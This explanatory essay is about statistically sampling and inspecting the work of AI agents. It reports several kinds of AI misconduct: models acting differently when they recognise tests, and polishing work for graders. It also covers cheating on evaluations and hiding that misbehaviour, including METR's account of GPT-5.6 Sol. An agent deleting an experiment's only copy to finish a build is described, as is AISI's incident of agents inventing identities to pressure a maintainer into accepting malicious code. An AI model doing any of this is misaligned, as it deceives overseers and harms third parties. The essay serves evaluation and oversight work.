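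Zou also found no gap where nobody had a reason to cut pollution on the scheduled days, either around sites that measured every day or around more than 800 sites that tracked pollutants with no legal limit. When 490 of the six-day sites closed, a gap of about 2.1% disappeared, mainly because pollution rose on the formerly monitored days. So the schedule seems to have reduced pollution on one day in six without shifting it to the other five.

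The gap was much larger than average in counties with more at stake. It was over 7% where the previous month's pollution had exceeded the annual standard, and there was no gap where pollution had been far below the standard. A vendor whose reports are close to the 4% limit would likewise have the most to gain from predicting the sample.

Like the polluters, local governments probably responded to the monitoring schedule, because counties that fail the standard face penalties. On monitored days, these governments were 10% more likely to issue air quality warnings, which ask people to drive less and save energy. The increase accounts for about 100 of the 6,232 warnings in the data.

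The problem may have continued after Zou's study. According to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Watchdog Finds Oversight in Agency Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025), the EPA's inspector general found worse air on unmonitored days at nearly 36% of the intermittently monitored sites. This figure is weak evidence by itself, because about half of all sites would have slightly worse air on unmonitored days by chance alone.

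Measuring more often seemed to help. At sites that measured every third day, the gap was under 0.3% and not statistically significant. Zou also considers a random schedule, but points out that it would be difficult to run because staff collect and analyse filters by hand. If the agency drew random dates a year ahead, local officials might still learn them. The supplier company doesn't need to plan ahead, because it can choose which reports to read after they arrive.

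### What a penalty means for an AI agent

An AI agent doesn't pay fines, so the vendor's calculation about skipped searches doesn't apply to it directly. If the company rejects a batch and changes nothing else, the same model with the same instructions will probably write much the same reports next month. A penalty can work only if the developer trains the agent on the results, the company replaces the agent, or losing money or customers gives the developer a reason to improve the agent.

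Training can have this effect even if the agent never calculates anything. In Ishikawa and Fontanari's simulations, more successful behaviour spreads by imitation, without anyone having to be rational. Training on inspectors' verdicts similarly makes whatever passed more common, and that can include skipped searches if they usually pass.

The developer's incentives can shape the agent even if the agent has none of its own. Zou compares the pollution gap to the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars polluted less during tests than in normal use because the company stood to gain if they passed.

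An agent's inspected work can be misleading for three reasons. The agent may behave differently when it recognises a test. It may polish the parts of its work that inspectors look at without improving the rest. Or it may satisfy the grader without doing the task, for example by reporting a search it never made.

### Behaving differently in a recognised test

The company might test the agent by slipping 20 invented suppliers into a month's requests. This test would work well only if the agent treated them like real ones.

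*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. The models read records from a collection of 746, with 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and answered up to five questions about where each record came from. The probability that a model rated a random test record as more test-like than a random record of real use ranged from 76% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 89% for Claude Opus 4.6. Guessing would give 50%. Within each developer's family of models, the newest did best.

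A model that scores about 88% could recognise 80% of tests while mistaking 20% of real requests for tests. Suppose the supplier agent can do this, and that it writes only fit reports when it suspects a test, but 10% of its other reports are unfit. It would recognise 16 of the 20 invented suppliers as tests, so on average only 2% of its test reports would be unfit, compared with 8% in real use. The company would conclude that the agent was well within the 4% limit when its true share of unfit reports was twice that.

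This example assumes that the agent acts on its suspicion, which Li and colleagues did not measure. They asked the models directly whether a record came from a test, so their results don't show how often a model would think of this unprompted. Models do sometimes raise the possibility themselves. Li and colleagues mention that Apollo Research, a testing organisation, found Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoning about being evaluated in up to a third of runs in one set of tests. Anthropic found that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% over its training, and it reports a significantly higher rate for the later Claude Sonnet 5 than for earlier models. These rates are lower bounds on how often models recognise a test, because a model can do so without mentioning it.

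Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which models saying they were being tested had little effect on what they did, and another in which recognising a test and acting on that recognition were separate abilities. But Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which altering the internal signals linked to test awareness changed how models behaved on safety tests.

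The uncertainty is already a practical problem for evaluators. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator who declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results seemed unreliable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings, and that readers should consider that absence alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

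### Drawing the sample from delivered work

The company can avoid this problem by sampling at random from reports the agent has already delivered. The agent wrote those reports for purchasing managers, before anyone had chosen which ones the expert would read. In the example above, about 8% of the sampled reports would be unfit on average, the same share as in the whole batch.

The agent might still suspect an inspection and write a better report as a result. But the report is a real one, so the manager who uses it benefits, and the expert is right to count it as fit. An agent that treated every request as a possible test would produce good work. However, the sample only describes the agent's work under the present arrangement, and the work could get worse if the company announced that it would stop checking.

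The argument is weaker if some reports are more likely to be selected than others and the agent or vendor can tell which. If the expert reads only reports on the largest suppliers, the vendor could use a better model for those and a cheaper one for the rest. A stratified sample is still safe, because the draw within each group is random. But if the expert corrects only the reports with low stated confidence, an agent could keep her from seeing bad reports by overstating its confidence.

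Checks on new versions are predictable too. If the expert always reads the first 30 or so reports from a new version, a vendor could use an expensive model for those reports and a cheaper one afterwards. Dodge's continuous plan has the same weakness, because the vendor can see when full checking ends. Lieberman's worst case of 46% unfit is more plausible if the vendor reacts to inspection. Continuing the ordinary random sample after a new version passes would expose such a switch.

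The company also needs a complete list to sample from. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou tested whether local officials switched off pollution monitors when they expected bad air. One monitor in Jersey City took 33% fewer samples on days with pollution alerts. Among more than 1,300 monitors, they found clusters with similar patterns in 14 metropolitan areas. If the vendor kept the list of supplier reports, it could likewise leave out the ones that went badly. The company should sample from its own list of requests and count a missing report as unfit. It should also keep its own copy of each report, so that nobody can revise one after learning that the expert has chosen it.

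Even a perfect random sample covers only the kinds of request that came up that month. To find out how the agent would handle a supplier with accounts in an unfamiliar language, the company may have to invent such a supplier, and the agent may then recognise the test. A finished report also doesn't always show whether the agent did something harmful while writing it.

AI developers monitor real use as well as running tests. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Claude Opus 5 and found attempts to get around restrictions, or to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. Because this was real use, it is less of a concern that the model might have recognized a test. But the figure includes only the attempts that the monitoring detected, so the true rate could be higher.

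### Polishing what the inspector sees

Random selection does not help when the agent makes every report more impressive to the expert without making it more accurate. A longer list of sources, a clear summary and a confident explanation of the rating could all have this effect, and the expert would see them in whichever reports she drew.

In the inspection game, polishing lowers d, the chance that the expert detects a fault. If she misses 20% of unfit reports and wrongly rejects 5% of fit ones, the company accepts a batch that is 10% unfit about 20% of the time. If polishing raised her miss rate to 50%, the company would accept the same batch about 51% of the time, even though the reports were no better.

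There is less direct evidence of polishing than of test recognition. Anthropic noticed that Claude Opus 4.8 tended to reason about how its outputs would be graded, but judged that this affected its behaviour only modestly. In the Microsoft studies, an improved display made people more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. Nobody had trained that agent to impress them, so an agent trained on reviewers' approval could plausibly have a larger effect.

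The company can reduce the risk by withholding some verdicts from the developer. The developer could train the agent on the expert's comments on 60 of her 80 reports, while a colleague's verdicts on the other 20 stay private. If the two experts once rejected reports at similar rates and the first expert's rate then fell much further, the agent might be learning her preferences instead of improving. With only 20 private verdicts a month, the company would need many months to detect a difference.

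Redoing a few reports from scratch would be more informative. For five of the 80, a second analyst could research the supplier without seeing the agent's report, then compare the conclusions. Like Zou's satellite, this is a measurement the inspected party did not prepare for. Redoing a report costs several times as much as an ordinary inspection, so it is better for finding what ordinary inspection misses than for estimating p.

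### Satisfying the grader without doing the task

An agent can also meet a stated test in a way that defeats the test's purpose. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a weak tendency for models to do this more often when they reason for longer, though the effect varied a lot in size between models. So a company can't count on extra reasoning time to prevent it.

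In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its time horizon, the human working time of tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup, so METR had to decide how to score the cheating. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, sometimes obtained information about hidden tests or expected answers instead of solving the task.

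| How METR scored the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | – |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, relying partly on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

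Counting cheating as failure measures whether the model can do the task within the rules. It may understate what the model could do if cheating were impossible, because a model that took a shortcut might have been able to solve the task honestly. METR also notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate is not a fixed property of the model.

These estimates depend on METR detecting the cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol also concealed misbehaviour in some cases. If a later model had a much cleaner record, METR would worry that it had only learned to avoid detection.

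The supplier company faces the same choice with an agent that writes "no insolvency filings found" in every report without searching. If the company counts only the 24 reports that miss a filing as unfit, p is 2%. If it counts every report with a skipped search as unfit, p is 100%. If it excludes reports with skipped searches, there are none left to count. A random sample of 80 reports gives a fair estimate of either percentage, but the company can't use the sample to decide which one it should be estimating.

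For the purchasing managers, 100% is the better answer. They read the report to learn whether a supplier has a filing, and they can't learn that from a sentence the agent would have written either way. The specification should therefore make a report unfit if the agent claims a search it did not make, even if what the report says about the supplier's filings happens to be true. The expert should check for this using a log that the agent can't edit, such as the register's own access records.

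## Rare and serious failures that samples miss

Random sampling measures common failures well. If an agent misses a bankruptcy in one report out of 25, the expert will find about three cases in her monthly sample of 80. If it does something disastrous in one report out of 10,000, she will find a case about once every ten years, on average.

### What a clean sample shows

Suppose she finds no critical errors in 80 reports, and let p stand here for the true share of reports that contain one. The chance that n randomly chosen reports are all clean is (1 − p)^n. The upper 95% limit on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

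(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 80 clean reports the limit is 3.7%, so the month's batch could still contain more than 40 reports with critical errors.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons reporting series of keyhole operations without a disaster. None of the published series in the paper included an injury to a major blood vessel that killed a patient or led to the loss of a limb. Depending on the series, the true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or even 12 in 100.

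| Clean reports in a row | Upper 95% limit on p | Time needed at 80 a month |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 3.7% | 1 month |
| 600 | 0.5% | 7.5 months |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 3 years |
| 30,000 | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 31 years |

Even if the expert read all 1,200 reports every month, reading 30,000 would take 25 months. The agent would also have to stay the same throughout.

The rule assumes that she recognises the failure when she sees it. If she misses a share m of such failures, the limit becomes roughly 3 ÷ (n × (1 − m)). For 80 clean reports, the limit is 4.6% if m is 20% and 37% if m is 90%. If nobody could detect the failure by reading the finished report, m is 100% and a clean sample sets no limit.

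Some statisticians object to using the upper limit in further calculations, and *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such caution can backfire. If a missed bankruptcy costs $20,000, a limit of 3.7% implies up to $880,000 of harm a month, but that is the worst plausible case rather than a best guess. The paper recommends starting from everything already known about the risk and updating it with the clean sample. Starting from "no information" doesn't give a single estimate, since two standard ways of expressing it give averages of 1.2% and 0.6% after 80 clean reports.

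*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several limits makes the pessimism worse. If the expert has seen none of five kinds of critical error in 80 reports, adding up five limits of 3.7% gives over 18%, although the same reports give a limit of 3.7% for all five together. Both objections are fair, but after 80 clean reports, an estimate of 1 in 10,000 would still rest almost entirely on what the company believed beforehand.

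### When one failure outweighs the rest

Suppose the company is choosing between two agents that can also update its purchasing system. With agent A, 4% of reports are unfit, and each unfit report costs $500, or $24,000 a month. With agent B, only 1% are unfit, which costs $6,000 a month. But once in 10,000 reports, agent B replaces a supplier's bank details with a fraudster's, and the company loses $5 million. This happens 0.12 times a month on average, so the expected loss is $600,000 a month. A sample of 80 reports would usually favour agent B, and would have less than a 1% chance of including this failure.

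*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability (2026)* similarly calculates risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its average severity. It treats safety as a hard constraint and leaves it out of an agent's overall reliability score, because good results elsewhere could hide a small chance of catastrophe. But the safety score is itself an average. An agent that causes the maximum harm in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as one that causes a tenth of that harm in 10% of tasks.

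Developers can look for rare failures by giving a model the same request many times. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, did this with 313 harmful requests and five fairly small models. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, using its most probable words, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. When it gave 10,000 varied answers to each, at least one was harmful for 74% of the requests. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 1.6% and 63.9%, so testing one answer per request missed a difference between the two models.

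The researchers also tested importance sampling, which needed a tenth to a twentieth as many samples as plain repetition. They altered the model's internal signals to make harmful answers more common, then gave each answer less weight to compensate. Suppose 50 of 500 answers from the altered model are harmful, and the original model is a thousandth as likely to produce each of them. The estimate for the original model is then 50/500 ÷ 1,000, or 1 in 10,000.

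A company that rents its agent from a vendor usually can't alter the model, so only the vendor could use this method. The method also relies on an automated grader to recognise harm, and on knowing which requests to test. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewording could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors (2025)* instead uses the riskiest requests in a small test set to estimate the risk across the much larger set of requests a model will receive in use. That works only if the test requests resemble later ones and the extrapolation holds in the extreme tail, which is difficult to check before the rare cases occur.

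### Low stakes and high stakes

In *low stakes alignment*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano draws a distinction that helps decide where sampling is enough. A situation is low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of an AI system's decisions, and care instead about its average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it.

In his formal version, ρ (rho) is the most any single decision can change the outcome, and k is the number of decisions the system makes before anyone can retrain it on the results. The stakes are low if ρ × k is small compared with everything at stake. For the supplier reports, with $500 at risk on each and 1,200 reports in the month between checks, ρ × k is $600,000, and the company would lose that much only if every report were unfit. More frequent checks reduce k, but for an agent that can change bank details,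 ρ is $5 million, so the stakes may be too high even when k is 1.

Christiano argues that when stakes are low, developers don't need to anticipate every difficult case. When the agent meets an unfamiliar kind of supplier, it may do badly for a while, but the developer can retrain it on the new cases before the losses add up. He wants the agent's total loss after T decisions, compared with a system that always does what people intend, to be at most about ρ × k × √T. Four times as many decisions would then allow only twice the loss. Mathematicians have proved such limits for a simple class of training problems that excludes neural networks. He expects something similar for neural networks but acknowledges he can't easily prove it.

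He also had a practical reason. He wanted to study how to give a system a good objective without solving every other problem at once, and researchers could define low stakes more clearly than they could define catastrophes.

Sampled inspection fits the same reasoning, provided that the company acts on a bad count and the expert's verdicts are sound. If the verdicts are unsound, many small harms can build up. Christiano himself warns that a society with strong safeguards could still deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces", none of which people understand. For example, an agent might rate one supplier one step too favourably in every report. Each report would pass because the expert tolerates one-step differences, and after two years that supplier might have most of the company's business.

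A later reviewer of the post thinks existing techniques are good enough to declare the low-stakes problem solved. That seems premature for work that people find hard to judge. In the third Microsoft study, participants accepted 46% of an agent's wrong answers, and retraining on verdicts like those would reinforce some of the errors. The reviewer also points out that many accounts of AI risk now involve deceptive systems making abrupt, irreversible changes, the case Christiano set aside.

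How people set up an agent partly determines how high the stakes are. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), outlines an argument that an AI research agent is safe even though it makes some errors. The argument holds only in a low-stakes setting, so the researchers design one. The agent works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre, which limits how many harmful actions the agent could combine. A false or manipulative paper could still do damage. The researchers don't think anyone can yet make a strong version of the whole argument, but the low-stakes setup is useful without the rest.

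### Defects that surface later

Some defects in work the expert has accepted cause no trouble until later. A security hole may do no harm until an attacker finds it, and badly organised code may work well until someone has to change it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that AI-generated code often includes bugs, which can create security holes. Mo (2026), in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, cites a study in which 35% of AI-generated code was less robust than human-written code. Over 90% of the weaknesses were missing checks for particular conditions. A program without such a check can run normally for months, then give a wrong result when an unusual input arrives.

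Research reports can have defects that even careful reading would not reveal. Mo also describes an evaluation which found that two automated research systems chose favourable datasets, let test data leak into training, misused metrics and picked results after seeing them. These faults were easy to overlook in the finished papers, and finding them required the systems' code and logs.

It is especially hard to detect when an agent runs many analyses and reports only the one that worked. If an agent tries 20 independent analyses of an effect that doesn't exist, and each has a 5% chance of a false positive, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look like a discovery. A paper that presents only that analysis may look the same as an honest one.

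An inspector can expose some hidden defects with a different check. Opening a report's sources will reveal most invented citations, nearly all of which an inspector would miss by reading the report alone. The specification can therefore require the expert to open a few citations in every report she samples. Hard-to-maintain code is more difficult to detect, because the extra work it causes depends on future changes that nobody has requested yet. A second programmer could make a small change to a sample of the agent's code and record how long it takes.

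### Harm done on the way to a good result

An agent can also finish a task correctly and do damage in the process. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from the 2,518 agent runs it examined. The agent ran out of disk space while building a software project, so it deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The project then built successfully, so the benchmark scored the run as solved, and an expert who read only the result would have agreed.

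A larger incident occurred at AISI, which tests AI models for the British government. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, describes 122 runs in which agents built on seven models tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

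AISI's security staff discovered this after they noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from, and examined the records of all the runs. Nobody had discovered it by reading the agents' answers.

A modest sample could easily have missed the behaviour. At a rate of 10 in 122, a random sample of 20 runs would include no such case about 18% of the time (0.918^20), even if the inspector recognised every one. The chance also depends heavily on the model:

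| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Chance that 20 runs at this rate show none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 1% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 56% |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | – |

The other five models had 44 clean runs between them, so the zero-failure bound puts the upper limit on their combined rate at 6.6%. Their rate could therefore have been higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's. These calculations treat the runs as independent, which they weren't. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind.

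The test conditions also differed from normal use. AISI deliberately gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. The task was hard, and some faulty instructions led agents to believe that they couldn't solve it within the rules. AISI can't yet tell to what extent the agents thought the exercise was fictional, and it has no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. The rate of 10 in 122 is therefore a poor estimate of how often an office agent would do such things, but the tests show that an agent can do them without being told to deceive anyone.

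### Reading the most dangerous work in full

The simplest response is to have an expert inspect every output whose failure the company couldn't tolerate. *Trustworthy Agentic AI (2026)* rates failures by how far the harm could spread, whether it can be reversed, how independently the agent was acting, and whether people could detect the problem before it did harm. The paper's ratings are illustrative and untested, but a buyer can use the criteria to decide which outputs need full inspection. A change of bank details scores badly on at least three criteria, because the agent acts alone, the company may not get the money back, and nobody may notice until the money is gone.

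Mo proposes three levels of review for scientific work: automated checks, human reading of a random sample and anything flagged, and full review of high-stakes claims. For the supplier agent, the levels might look like this:

| Work | Check | Expert hours a month |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,200 reports | A script compares them with the insolvency register | Almost none |
| 80 reports chosen at random | The expert reads them in full | 80 |
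| 30 reports of a kind that often goes wrong | The expert reads them in full and counts them separately | 30 |
| 20 reports on suppliers the company could not replace | The expert reads them before anyone uses them | 20 |
| Every change to bank details | A person confirms it with the supplier by phone | None, since purchasing staff can do it |

Full inspection reduces the risk but does not remove it. Suppose 2% of the 20 crucial reports each month have a critical error, which is about five errors a year. An expert who misses 20% of them would let through about one a year. A second independent reader with the same miss rate would reduce that to about one every five years, but would need another 20 hours a month.

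Mo would also allow lighter checks once an agent has done well in a field. That suits ordinary reports but not the crucial ones. If a year of monthly samples, 960 reports in all, contained no critical errors, the company would know only that the rate of such errors is below about 0.3%.

### Looking where failures are likely

Serious failures often occur on identifiable tasks. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models (2026)* tested 34 models on medical questions. When the models answered without reference material, more than half of them made high-risk errors on each of the 15 riskiest questions. All 34 got the worst question wrong, and 33 of those errors were high-risk. Several questions remained dangerous when results were averaged across conditions, including those where the models were given evidence or could search for it.

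If supplier reports follow a similar pattern, targeted reading could uncover serious errors at a much higher rate per hour. Suppose six of the month's reports have critical errors, and three of those six are among the 30 reports on firms in countries with unfamiliar registers. An expert who read those 30 would see three of the errors, while 30 reports chosen at random would contain 0.15 on average.

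The company should count the results of targeted reading separately from those of the random sample. Targeted reading depends on the company knowing where to look, so the random sample still has to cover problems that nobody expected. Each serious error from either source can go into a permanent test set for new versions of the agent. The medical results also suggest that a second AI model should not be the only check, because it may fail on the same cases.

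### Reading the agent's records

To find harm an agent caused along the way, inspectors have to check what it did as well as what it delivered. The records they need may not be available, at least to outsiders. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 automated research systems and found that 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. A buyer should require such records in the contract, since a vendor can't easily recreate them afterwards.

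The records are also long. The runs that Rahman, Kim and colleagues studied averaged about 30 steps in software and computer-use tasks, and some had 200. When the researchers asked six leading AI models to find the first mistake in a run, the best succeeded in only 26.8% of software runs and 32.3% of computer-use runs, and accuracy fell as runs got longer. A much smaller model that the researchers trained for this task did better and also worked on scientific tasks it had not seen in training.

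Finding the first mistake is harder than spotting a particular dangerous action. A script can list every deletion, payment and outgoing message without assessing the agent's reasoning. Suppose the supplier agent does something harmful in one run out of 10,000, and a monitor flags 90% of those runs and 1% of harmless ones. The expert would review about 12 flagged runs a month, nearly all of them false alarms, and find a harmful one about every nine months. With 80 random runs a month, she would find one about every ten years, even if she inspected each record perfectly. The monitor is clearly better for finding harmful runs, as long as someone thought to include the relevant kind of action.

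Periodic inspection can also find damage too late to undo it, as when a review at the end of the month discovers that an experiment was deleted. AISI's general network monitoring caught its incident only after agents had been breaking the rules for up to three days. The institute is now building monitors that can flag or block an action during an evaluation.

### Checking old work again

Delayed re-inspection suits defects that take time to show. Each month, a second expert could recheck 20 of the 80 reports the first expert read six months earlier, using any information that has emerged since. Suppose that after a year she has found 12 unfit reports among 240, and the first expert had passed five of those 12. The first expert's miss rate would be about 42%, although with only 12 cases the estimate is very rough.

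The second expert should judge each report by what the agent could have found when writing it. Otherwise, a report would look unfit whenever its supplier later failed. Rahman and colleagues apply the same rule to agents' steps, counting a step as a mistake only if it was wrong on the evidence available at the time.

Old work is also worth checking again when someone discovers a new kind of failure. After its incident, AISI began auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour that might have gone unnoticed. Similarly, if the supplier company learned that the agent had misread one country's register, it could find and recheck all its old reports on suppliers in that country.

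### Limiting what the agent can do unchecked

The remaining response is to limit the harm a single failure can do, instead of trying to prove that failures are rare. If the supplier agent can read registers but can't send messages, delete files or alter the purchasing system, its worst mistake is a bad report. For the two agents compared earlier, removing permission to change bank details would eliminate agent B's $600,000 expected monthly loss and make agent B the better choice. In Christiano's terms, the restriction lowers ρ, which no feasible amount of sampling could do.

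Restrictions also make the agent less useful. AISI had allowed internet access so that its agents could download tools, and Buhl and colleagues' offline agent couldn't search an insolvency register. But many restrictions can be narrower than a complete ban. For example, the supplier agent could be allowed to connect only to approved registers, work on copies of files, and prepare changes for a person to approve. AISI has decided to make its staff justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default.

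Human approval works only if people look at what they approve. If staff had to approve every web search, they would probably soon stop reading the requests and could approve a dangerous one. The company should therefore reserve approval for the few actions it couldn't undo.

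## What happens after a batch fails

Suppose the expert finds eight unfit reports in June's sample of 80. The plan allows seven, so the company rejects the batch. It can correct those eight immediately, but nobody has checked the other 1,120. The company could send them back to the agent, recall reports that purchasing managers have already used, pay the vendor less, stop using the agent, or have the expert read all the unchecked reports.

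### Looking for the cause first

The right response depends on why the reports failed. The Office of Federal Procurement Policy gave its evaluators "decision tables", which list possible causes for each kind of poor performance. In one example, a contract allows 8% of vehicles to be out of commission and the actual rate is 10%, because too many vehicles are waiting for parts. The contractor may not be at fault if the government supplied the parts late, but it probably is if it ordered urgent parts as routine ones. Failures that the government caused do not count against the contractor. Similarly, a vendor should not lose money over missed insolvency filings if the company let its subscription to the register lapse.

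Knowing the cause can also narrow the search. Suppose 90 of the 1,200 suppliers are in one country, six of those 90 are in the sample, and all six reports are unfit. Of the other 74 sampled reports, only two (2.7%) are unfit. The company could recheck the remaining 84 reports on that country's suppliers before deciding whether to read anything else. It should be careful with weaker patterns, because someone who divides a batch after seeing the results can usually find a grouping that makes the rest look good.

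If nobody can find the cause, the company may have to suspend the agent. If the agent writes 60 reports a day and 10% are unfit, each day of suspension prevents about six unfit reports but leaves managers waiting for all 60. Recalling old reports is harder, because the company needs a record of who used which one. It makes sense to start with reports on suppliers whose contracts nobody has signed yet.

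### Reading the whole batch

Full screening means that the expert reads every report in a rejected batch and someone corrects the unfit ones. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve*, from the US standards institute's handbook of statistics, shows how to calculate the quality of what goes out under this rule. If the company accepts the batch, the unread reports still contain p × (N − n) unfit ones on average, where N is the size of the batch and n the size of the sample. If it rejects the batch, none remain. The average share of unfit reports released is therefore:

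average share released = P(accept) × p × (N − n) ÷ N

When 10% of the 1,200 reports are unfit, the batch has a 0.446 probability of passing. On average, 0.446 × 0.10 × 1,120 ÷ 1,200, or about 4.2%, of the reports are still unfit after inspection. The expert reads the 80 sampled reports, plus the other 1,120 if the batch fails, for an average of 80 + 0.554 × 1,120, or about 700 reports.

| True share unfit | Average share unfit after screening | Average reports read each month |
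|---|---|---|
| 4% | 3.7% | 97 |
| 6% | 5.0% | 200 |
| 7.25% | 5.3% | 330 |
| 10% | 4.2% | 701 |
| 15% | 1.0% | 1,119 |

At worst, an average of about 5.3% of released reports are unfit, which happens when a little over 7% of the reports the agent writes are unfit. If the agent is worse than that, the released reports are better, because the expert ends up reading nearly everything it writes. The worst average is above the company's 4% limit, so screening under this plan does not guarantee that the limit is met. Lowering the acceptance number from 7 to 5 would bring the worst average down to about 3.7%, but the expert would then read about 193 reports a month instead of 97 when the agent is exactly at the limit.

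The 4.2% is an average over many months, and no single month matches it. Each month, managers receive either an accepted batch with about 112 unfit reports or a screened batch with none.

The formula assumes a perfect inspector. If the expert missed 30% of unfit reports and wrongly rejected 2% of fit ones, a batch that is 10% unfit would pass 59% of the time, and screening a failed batch would still leave some unfit reports in it. On average, about 6.9% of the released reports would be unfit. The formula also assumes the company holds the reports until the expert has finished. If managers use them as they arrive, all 120 unfit reports will have gone out before screening begins, and screening can only help with a recall.

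If an unfit report costs only $500, Deming's break-even share is 20%. Screening a batch that is 10% unfit would then cost more than it saves, and the company would do better to look for the cause and recheck only the reports it affects.

### Sending the work back to the agent

A factory worker who repairs a rejected part usually knows what is wrong with it, and an inspector can measure the result. An agent, however, can easily keep rewriting a rejected report until an automated grader passes it. Each attempt is another chance for an unfit report to pass.

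If the grader passes 30% of unfit reports and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k unfit attempts passes is 1 − 0.7^k, or 83% for five attempts.

Suppose the agent always writes a fit report on 1,140 of the 1,200 suppliers and never on the other 60, perhaps because it can't read their accounts. Suppose also that the grader never rejects a fit report. The table shows the effect of allowing more attempts:

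| Attempts allowed | Unfit reports that pass | Share unfit among passed reports | Reports still rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 1.6% | 42 |
| 2 | 31 | 2.6% | 29 |
| 5 | 50 | 4.2% | 10 |
| 10 | 58 | 4.9% | 2 |

With more attempts, the number of unfit reports that managers receive more than triples, even though the grader's count of rejected reports falls from 42 to 2.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same pattern in code. They had models write programs for each task in the HumanEval benchmark until one passed the benchmark's tests, then ran a fuller set of hidden tests on the programs that passed. Among those programs, the share that were wrong rose with the number of attempts. Easy tasks passed within a few attempts, so later attempts went mostly to hard tasks, where a wrong program was more likely to pass the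 benchmark's tests.

They also calculated how many attempts to allow. If a wrong program does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models compared, even if computing was free. If a wrong program does enough harm, it was best not to use the model at all. The models, from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families, are now old, and for some of them the share of wrong programs rose only slowly. The best limit for a current agent could be quite different, but the same effect will occur wherever some tasks are much harder than others and the grader makes mistakes.

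In practice, attempts are rarely independent. An agent that keeps submitting nearly the same report may keep getting the same verdict, in which case retries let through fewer unfit reports than the table indicates. An agent that sees the grader's comments may instead learn what satisfies the grader. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a case in which revising an agent against an AI judge raised the agent's score only by bringing its wording closer to the judge's, and left its precision at finding defects unchanged. A survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), cites work in which a grader's scores kept rising over repeated rounds while the true quality of the text fell.

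According to *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), choosing the best-scoring of several outputs typically improves true quality at first, then reduces it as the number of outputs grows. A low cap on attempts therefore makes more sense than banning retries. If the company in the example allowed two attempts, 29 reports would remain rejected, and the expert could read them in 29 hours.

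She would not see the 31 unfit reports that had passed. To catch those, the company can use a second grader that checks each report once and never returns its comments to the agent. If this grader also misses 30% of unfit reports, and its mistakes are independent of the first one's, about nine of the 31 would get through. If both graders miss the same kinds of faults, nearly all of them could.

The fresh grader needs testing on work that was not used to tune it. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a judge exactly matched human labels 80% of the time on the 15 directories used for tuning, but only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 software projects.

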